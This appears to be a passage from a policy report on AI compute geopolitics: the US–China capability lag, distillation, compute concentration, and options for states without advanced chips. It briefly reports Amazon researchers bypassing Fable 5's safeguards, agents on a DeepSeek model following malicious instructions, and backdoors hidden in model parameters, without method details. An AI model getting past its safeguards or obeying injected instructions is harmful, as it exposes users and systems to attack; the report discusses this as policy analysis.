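The gap also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did worse, scoring 32.2% in a test of cyberattack ability on which top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That result is tentative because CAISI had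 only one benchmark of 41 tasks for Kimi K3. Future comparisons will be harder still because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its parameters (Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a low cyber score may partly reflect the company's choice.

Two broader measures give lags closer to Raschka's. Epoch AI's index of general capability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

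| Test | Lag of open or Chinese models | Compute ratio that would produce this lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | 93 days | 1.4 to 1 |
| General capability index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1.5 to 1 |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 1.5 to 1 |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | 1.8 to 2.0 to 1 |
| Public and private benchmarks (CAISI) | 8 months | 2.2 to 1 |
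| Private benchmarks only | 8–10 months | 2.2 to 2.7 to 1 |

The last column assumes growth of 3.3 times a year. The measured lag is roughly three times as long on better tests, but even ten months is less than half of what the formula predicts for a ratio of 10.

Raschka points out that American developers may also have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers test their models before release too, so only the difference in waiting time matters. If American companies hold their models back three months longer, the ten-month lag on private benchmarks becomes 13 months, which corresponds to a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

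### Efficient algorithms and shared methods

A developer with less compute can compensate by using it more efficiently. Chinese companies have worked hard to do this, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). They rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models to reduce computation. DeepSeek found a way for a model to relate the words in a long text to one another with less computation, and Moonshot designed a model to run on 4-bit numbers.

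But American developers look for such savings too, and have some advantages in finding them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers need a lot of compute to test whether an idea still works at large scale. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind modern language models, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore thinks it more likely that the compute-rich companies innovate faster.

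Copying an AI advance is easier than inventing it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors built similar models within months. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4×10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

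Epoch AI objects that both sides copy each other. American companies read DeepSeek's papers too, and if both sides get the same improvement, the leader still has ten times as much compute. This is correct about the ratio, but shared methods still shorten the follower's lag in time. The formula above assumes that the follower's methods are as old as its level of compute, about 1.9 years in the main case. If the follower learns new methods immediately, it lags only in compute.

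Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a = 3 every year. The effective compute of both countries, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows 3.3 × 3 = 9.9 times a year. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, but the leader was at that level much more recently:

L = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(a)) = 2.303 / 2.293 ≈ 1.0 year

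Sharing methods cuts the follower's lag from 23 months to 12. If the follower needs seven months to copy each method, as with AlphaFold 2, the lag is about 15 months. Publishing less would therefore lengthen American companies' lead even if nobody's supply of chips changed.

### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends a leading model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This way, its model can gain much of the capability that the stronger model's developer used compute to produce.

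Smaller models trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 came closer to matching it in mathematics than in science. A version of the Chinese model Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on hard science questions, against 71.5% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science.

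Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The method needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude.

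The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain why the lag is longer in cybersecurity. American developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks, which would leave fewer useful answers to copy.

American companies made distillation harder in 2026, with mixed results. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one anonymous source who attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. Chinese companies had also released few flagship models since late July, which some observers took as proof that they had depended on distillation.

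Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ended that lull in October. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) presents it as the clearest counterexample because the company improved its model after the defences had tightened. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's jump in performance to new architecture. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, similarly wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation could have made only a relatively small contribution.

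K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it seems because it is a further-trained version of K3, which Moonshot released in July. It does show that Chinese progress is not all distillation, but distillation could still save a factor of two or three. The delay at Z.ai suggests that some companies depend on distillation more than Moonshot does.

### Concentrating scarce compute

Even the richest developers use only a small part of their compute for the final training run of a flagship model, but the formula treats a country's compute as if all of it went into one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers owned or rented at the end of 2025.

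| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China at that time. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for inference. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

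China easily has enough compute to train one flagship model. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy 100,000 H100s for about three months. That many chips would be 6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and 2% of what Pilz and Khan project China will have at the end of 2026. A Chinese company that devotes a larger share of its compute to its best model can come closer to the leaders than the national totals imply, but it will run fewer experiments, train fewer other models and have less capacity for users.

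The American companies also differ greatly in what they achieve with their compute. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet its model led Raschka's comparison a year later. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at launch the model outscored Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index. Amazon owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, but its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models in December, nearly twice Moonshot's lag. A developer needs a great deal of compute to compete at all, but above that level, skill and focus can outweigh a severalfold difference in compute.

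### Adding the explanations together

The effects of these causes multiply, so moderate effects are enough to explain a short lag. The table below is based on three assumptions: better methods triple efficiency every year, distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, and Chinese developers put twice as large a share of their compute into their best models as American developers do.

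| What the model includes | Remaining US advantage | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 10 to 1 | 3.3 times | 23 months |
| Shared methods | 10 to 1 | 9.9 times | 12 months |
| Shared methods and distillation | 3.3 to 1 | 9.9 times | 6.3 months |
| Shared methods, distillation and concentration | 1.7 to 1 | 9.9 times | 2.7 months |

Other combinations would fit equally well, so the table cannot show how much each cause contributes. It does show that a three-month lag is compatible with a tenfold lead in compute. The eight-month lag that CAISI measured is easier to explain, because distillation and concentration together would have to save only a factor of 2.2 in compute when methods are shared.

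The same arithmetic suggests that if American companies prevented distillation completely, the remaining advantage would rise from 1.7:1 to 5:1, and the lag from under three months to more than eight.

In November 2026, Chinese developers lost some of their access to compute and some of their ability to distill American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how the new rule on offshore chips coincided with the American companies' campaign against copying. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times.

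A company's best model is three months old on average if it releases a flagship every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot's average lag behind the leaders would therefore grow by about three months, even if every new model came as close to them as K3.1 Pro did. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has not yet lost all of its foreign compute. Still, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever engineering has made chips unimportant.

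Evidence from before the rule is mixed. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Tang Jie, then the head of Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Mozilla also notes that the gap between open and closed models resets with every round of releases, so it is hard to tell from a few months of data whether it is closing.

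### What else compute buys

A benchmark score measures one finished model, but most compute goes to other things. Experiments are the largest item in research budgets. OpenAI probably had about 870,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, which was half of its compute and nearly a third of what China had for all purposes. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that even with copying, they still have to find out what works at scale.

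Reinforcement learning also takes a growing amount of compute. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Every attempt requires inference, and long tasks such as fixing software need a lot of it. Distillation can replace only part of this process, because a model learns some skills best from its own mistakes. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro best illustrates Chinese efficiency, but even it improved largely because of more compute. According to Maier, its gains over K3 came mainly from reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks, with substantially more compute than before.

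After training, compute determines how many people can use a model and how long it can work on each request. OpenAI uses half of its compute to serve around a billion users. Chinese developers have less compute available for customers, particularly if they reserve much of it for their flagship models.

Compute can also run AI agents that do research. A developer with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies of an equally demanding model on its own technical problems. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from such agents to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same. If American methods improved fourfold each year and Chinese methods threefold, a 10-to-1 advantage in effective compute would become nearly 18 to 1 after two years. That would require American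 companies to keep their new methods secret, since published ones would help both sides.

### The best model or the most deployment?

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (April 2025), compute policy researcher Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that this would matter less than it seemed. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. Compute therefore limits how many leading developers a country can support and how widely they can deploy their models, more than it limits the quality of its best model.

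Heim also described AI systems as virtual employees. If each needs the same compute, a country with ten times as much can run ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. Their work would raise productivity, and the country could reinvest the gains. His prediction of parity was somewhat premature, since most tests still show a lag of several months. But that lag is far smaller than the difference in compute, as his argument implies.

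Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, agrees that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if compute and a race to build human-level AI were all that mattered. But he thinks China is mostly competing to make models efficient, to get people to use them, and to put AI into cars, robots and factories. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. The Chinese robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

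Price helps explain this popularity. For routine work, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones, according to a Mozilla executive cited in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The difference is much smaller among the strongest models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that running Artificial Analysis' tests cost $0.95 per task for Kimi K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, but up to 41% more on the other two.

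Open weights also weaken one of Heim's premises. A Chinese company needs its own compute to sell access to a model, but anyone who downloads the model supplies their own. Chinese models can therefore be used far more widely than Chinese chips could support, and many probably run on American chips.

However, a developer earns little or nothing when someone downloads its open model for free, while the cloud company that runs the model charges by the hour. Chan acknowledges that American developers, which mostly sell access to closed models, earn far more directly from their use. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Interconnects suggests that customers keep paying because the best closed models continue to make more valuable tasks possible, while open models cut the cost of tasks that closed ones could already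 do.

Revenue in turn pays for more compute. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Adoption could still bring China influence and industrial productivity that its AI developers' revenue does not reflect. But it does not give those developers enough income to close the compute gap, even where they can find chips to buy.

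## What can states without advanced chips do?

Most governments cannot make advanced AI chips or buy them on the American or Chinese scale. Many still want AI services that another country cannot switch off. They can rent computing power from American companies, build data centres with imported chips, share capacity with allies, use whatever their own industries supply as bargaining leverage, run open-weight models, or try to buy Chinese hardware. Most governments combine several of these.

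### Renting from American companies

Renting is the cheapest way to start. A ministry pays for chips by the hour, or for a model by the amount of text processed, and gets current technology without waiting for a data center to be built. But the supplier can stop the service, as the US government made one supplier do in June 2026.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic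 could not reliably check nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, while its older models kept working.

The order stretched export law in two ways, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Mayer Brown. It treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had long held that remote access was not an export. It also applied to all foreigners, including those from allied countries, although it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

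The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the report's one working attack. Anthropic trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Most foreign users lost Fable 5 for 19 days, as Americans did, but foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 did much worse. The US government let a group of American organisations have it back on 26 June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reached an agreement in early June to use the model, but National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that Anthropic then told the agency it would not get access. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most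 powerful model, months later* (2026). By then there was a version 5.1, which the agency still could not use (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations with an earlier preview of Mythos, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept that preview throughout.

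The suspension did little lasting damage, because most users could switch to another model for three weeks. Foreign governments worried more about the precedent, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the suspension a wake-up call for Europe. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that European governments will gradually move national security data to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American technology. It cites the June announcement by France's domestic intelligence agency that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French one.

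A government that rents chips and chooses its own model is protected if any one model is withdrawn. But it still depends on the company that operates the chips, which could cut off its access, just as Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's accounts.

### Europe's gigafactories

If a state's own companies run chips on its territory, it no longer depends on a foreign operator, but it still depends on the chip supplier. The European Union is trying to build this capacity from a low base. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, measured by electrical power. The project lists AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts from company announcements, news reports and existing datasets. This list can miss unannounced sites and, for future years, include sites that are never built.

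*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also puts the EU's share below 5%. According to the paper, all the major AI data centres reported in Europe combined appear to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle site. That site's 700,000 H100e equal about 4% of the compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so the two estimates are consistent.

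Europe's share of AI compute may be shrinking. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026. It estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year and that capacity is currently growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, the world would have 66 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Europe's share would be about 3%.

| EU programme | Plan | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
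|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | 19 sites in 16 countries | €2.6 billion | Existing network attached to public supercomputers |
| AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites | About €30 billion, of which the EU has committed €1 billion | Call for bids open, no winners |

EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and its participating states, runs both programmes. The gigafactories have been slow to start. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November, winners early in 2027, and operation within 18 months of signing, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. In October the deadline moved to 3 December because nobody had bid (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders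 for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now also lists a deadline of 4 February 2027. At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, is preparing a bid (Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026)). Even on the original timetable, the first site was unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

The funding method may explain some of the hesitation. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction. These purchases are worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. Taxpayers therefore lose nothing if a site never opens, but private investors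 must put up the money first and find customers for most of the capacity. A further €4 billion of EU money depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed.

To make gigafactories profitable, the call allows American hyperscalers to become their main early customers and exempts those companies' services from the sovereignty conditions. The chips will probably be American too, since the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. A gigafactory could therefore count towards Europe's share of compute, measured by location, while adding little compute that European companies use.

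Seven sites with about 100,000 chips each, the size in the EU's earlier plans, would supply 1.8 million H100e if all the chips were B300s. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commission expects the gigafactories and the AI Factories to more than double the EU's AI compute. But if the world's stock doubles every year from 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, the seven sites would have less than 1% of it at the end of 2028. In Europe 2031's forecast, which depends more on private projects than on these sites, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and falls to just over 5% by 2031 as other regions build faster.

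### India's subsidised rental and Japan's public machine

India has spent less and got chips running sooner. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme of about $1.2 billion that began in 2024, the government pays up to 40% of the bill when approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from Indian cloud companies. It does not build data centres itself. By early 2026 the programme had about 38,000 chips, at an average price of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Sarvam, a start-up in Bangalore, received 4,096 H100s through the programme and released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that February.

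India's scheme gives local developers cheap access to chips, and the cloud companies bear much of the loss if chips sit idle. It does not protect India from an American export ban, because nearly all the chips are American designs. The scheme is also small. Many of its chips are slower than an H100, but even if all of them were as fast, they would make up 0.07% of the world's compute at the end of 2026.

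Japan has taken the more traditional course and bought a public supercomputer. ABCI 3.0 opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. It has about half a percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. That is enough for Japanese researchers to train specialised models and test foreign ones without needing anyone's permission. But it could not serve a country of 120 million people, and it falls further behind every year unless the government keeps buying hardware.

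### What would 10,000 chips cost?

A middle-income state that wanted 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips would need roughly $675 million before it could run anything. This estimate uses Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per chip and a Bank of America finding, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the investment in a data centre. The other assumptions are illustrative.

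| Initial investment | Assumption | Cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 at $40,000 | 400 |
| Servers, network and storage | 35% of the price of the chips | 140 |
| Building, cooling and power connection | 20% of the total | 135 |
| Total | | 675 |

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing computing equipment | Every five years | 108 |
| Replacing the building and its equipment | Every 15 years | 9 |
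| Interest | 10% on half the investment, on average | 34 |
| Electricity | 28 megawatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | 25 |
| Repairs and spare parts | 3% of the price of computing equipment | 16 |
| Staff | 100 people at $100,000 | 10 |
| Total | | 202 |

More than half of the yearly cost goes to replacing equipment and only an eighth goes to electricity, so cheap power is a weaker reason to build than many governments suppose.

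Each chip costs its owner about $2.30 an hour, whether or not anyone uses it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 such chips on just over 200 megawatts, so 100 megawatts would support about 50,000 chips, each earning some $5.50 an hour. If renting a chip costs that much, owning is cheaper for a state that uses its chips more than 42% of the time. If rents halved, the threshold would be 84%. A government that buys 10,000 chips before it has users for them will probably waste money.

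A state with 10,000 B300s, equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, would own about 0.05% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. Running the chips at a third of their rated speed, it could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in nearly a year, or one on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 in under three days.

### Pooling compute with allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies build AI data centres in one another's countries, in a loose coalition led by the United States. They argue that power grids and local opposition will limit building in the United States, while Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has cool weather and wind, and several allies have capital to invest. Members would speed up approvals for one another's projects, invest together in weak parts of the supply chain such as critical minerals, and cooperate on safety research. The coalition would also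 make the United States less dependent on the Gulf, the site of its largest overseas projects so far.

The argument is based on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years in each of ten countries. The model combines the costs of construction, equipment, power and taxes with expected revenue, and is used to calculate how the result changes when one of these inputs changes. In the model, a typical American site is worth about $10 billion over its life.

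| Change to an American site | Loss over 12 years (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | 550 |
| Electricity at twice the price | 441 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| A hot climate instead of Finland's | 60 |

Opening a data center late costs so much because chips earn the most when they are new. Countries that build quickly therefore do best. The researchers estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians from completed and announced projects, and exclude planning before approval. An American site that opened a year late would drop from second place to fifth.

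Governments could attract investors more cheaply by speeding up approvals than by offering subsidies. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100-megawatt site. Germany could give investors a similar benefit at much lower public cost by cutting a year from its approval process. The exact ranking of countries matters less, because a small error in expected demand could change it. A 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the Emirates' 3.5% advantage over the United States.

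The coalition would secure less for its smaller members than for the United States. The Carnegie researchers compare a country or bloc that hosts compute to a member of the oil cartel OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit share of world supply would give it leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. But carrying out the threat would badly hurt the host, as it would the Emirates. A loose network also gives no member a right to use another's chips or models. The Carnegie paper appeared on 8 June 2026, four days before Washington cut off both allies and adversaries. An ally would be wise to ask for a written guarantee of access before it gives up land and electricity. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes.

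*Europe 2031* points out that building data centers in more countries does not produce more chips. In its most ambitious scenario, Europe reaches 15% of world compute by 2031, and most of the increase comes out of the US share.

The EU has gone further in pooling computing power than any wider group of democracies. Through EuroHPC, member states match EU funding for supercomputers and share the machines. The nearest American equivalent is Pax Silica, a government initiative to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. The Carnegie researchers think its data centre plans may focus mainly on the Gulf.

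### Bargaining with a chokepoint

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each demand chips, models or guarantees in return for EUV machines, processors or memory. A country that threatens to withhold these exports loses nothing if its demands are met, but otherwise it must either back down or harm its own largest companies.

Taiwan has tried using chip export restrictions to put pressure on a country that could do little in return. In September 2025 it announced that 47 kinds of chip products would need approval for export to South Africa, which wanted Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the measure two days later, after South Africa offered talks.

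A stronger opponent can retaliate faster than a chip embargo takes effect. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, car makers began to run short of chips within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. If the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea imposed an embargo on the United States, it would stop only new deliveries, and the United States could retaliate even more painfully than China did.

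These countries have had more success when they offer something. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, which lowered its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and largest companies, two of which make most of the memory Nvidia needs. Neither side called the deal an exchange for memory, but Nvidia had good reason to please its suppliers. But in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues could still find no major concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea.

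Allies also have influence when Washington wants their help. The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on advanced AI cannot work without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The handful of governments with enough to offer could therefore ask for guaranteed access to American models in return for tighter controls on China. Refusing to help would not require them to break a contract or stop a factory.

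### Running open-weight models

Any state can download an open-weight model and run it on modest hardware, and nobody can withdraw the copy. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the larger model with plenty of room for users' conversations. At the cost per chip in the budget above, that server and its share of a building would cost about $540,000.

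The strongest open models are mostly Chinese. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages. It had earlier used Meta's Llama. India announced early in 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to keep users' data in the country.

A state without advanced chips can rent access to the same models, usually on American hardware. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. They see a contradiction in American policy, because Washington wants the world to use American chips and American models, but each new data centre full of Nvidia chips also gives Chinese models a place to run. This spreads Chinese influence and can earn Chinese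 developers money. Moonshot, for example, requires large providers of Kimi K3 to negotiate terms with it.

Third countries benefit from being able to get Chinese models from many suppliers, because if one stops, they can use the identical model through another. The United States could order American cloud companies to drop Chinese models, but customers would move to other providers, and the order would not affect copies already downloaded. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so the June order gave foreign users a reason to consider one.

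Security is a bigger concern. The US testing centre CAISI found in September 2025 that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models it tested. A user can add safeguards, but it is very hard to find a weakness that somebody has hidden in the parameters. A state that relies on Chinese releases will also be several months behind the best American models, and Moonshot or Alibaba can decide at any time not to release the parameters of its next model. The state could keep using the models it already had, but they would fall further behind newer ones.

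### Buying Chinese chips

A state would not need American export licences to buy Chinese chips, but hardly any are for sale, because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. A buyer would need about 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950s to match the computing speed of 10,000 Nvidia B300s. That is roughly 5% of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At the power use Epoch AI projects for Huawei's newest building in Horinger, the Ascend chips would need about 90 megawatts, compared with 28 for the B300s.

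The buyer would also risk trouble with the US government. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office retracted the statement almost at once.

China could still offer a few chips to governments it wants to win over, along with engineers, loans and open models. A state that accepted would replace one foreign supplier with another that has slower chips and less mature software. For now, the possibility of a Chinese offer is more useful as leverage in negotiations with the US government than as a source of compute.

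### States with almost no compute

Many countries have no AI data centre that could serve even their own universities. The UN Development Programme reported in 2024 that only 5% of African AI specialists had the compute they needed, and South Africa was the only African country in the census of AI cloud regions by Hawkins and colleagues. Several schemes aim to change this, but they have delivered much less than they announced.

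- Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced in March 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, with plans for some 12,000 across five countries.
- African governments called for a $60 billion AI fund at a meeting in Kigali in April 2025. This was a target, and other governments and investors would have to provide much of the money.
- Italy and the UN Development Programme opened an AI hub in Rome in June 2025, which tries to connect African companies with computing time, data and partners.
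- The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking for $3 billion for a global AI fund in February 2026. At the cost per chip in the budget above, the whole sum would buy about 44,000 B300s, fewer than half as many chips as one European gigafactory.

The UN has so far been better at creating institutions than at supplying compute. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither provides compute.

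Some development experts conclude that such countries need access and skills more than chips of their own. The budget above mostly supports this view. With $5 million a year, a government could rent about 100 B300s around the clock, or 1,000 for five weeks when its researchers have a model to train. If it bought chips instead, it would pay for them even during power cuts and months when nobody needed them. Having a machine also does not guarantee that people can use it. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a supercomputer's place in a published ranking does not establish that outside researchers may use it.

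There are good arguments for building a data centre at home instead of renting compute abroad. Skilled people leave countries where they cannot do their work, and a data centre may persuade some of them to stay. A state that rents has to pay in foreign currency, often dollars, and a small customer may be the first to lose capacity in a shortage. Health and tax records may also be too sensitive to send abroad.

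These arguments justify owning a little compute, but not 10,000 chips. A government could rent compute for research and training, and keep a few servers of its own for services that must not stop. A hospital network running an open model on its own servers would have been unaffected on 12 June 2026. Such servers would not have helped ENISA, which wanted Mythos 5 because no open model was as good at finding software flaws.

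## What could shrink the US lead?

The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that American companies have to renew their lead in AI compute almost every year. To do so, they need Taiwanese factories, electricity, building permits and willing investors. China could also narrow the gap by learning to make better chips.

### A blockade or war over Taiwan

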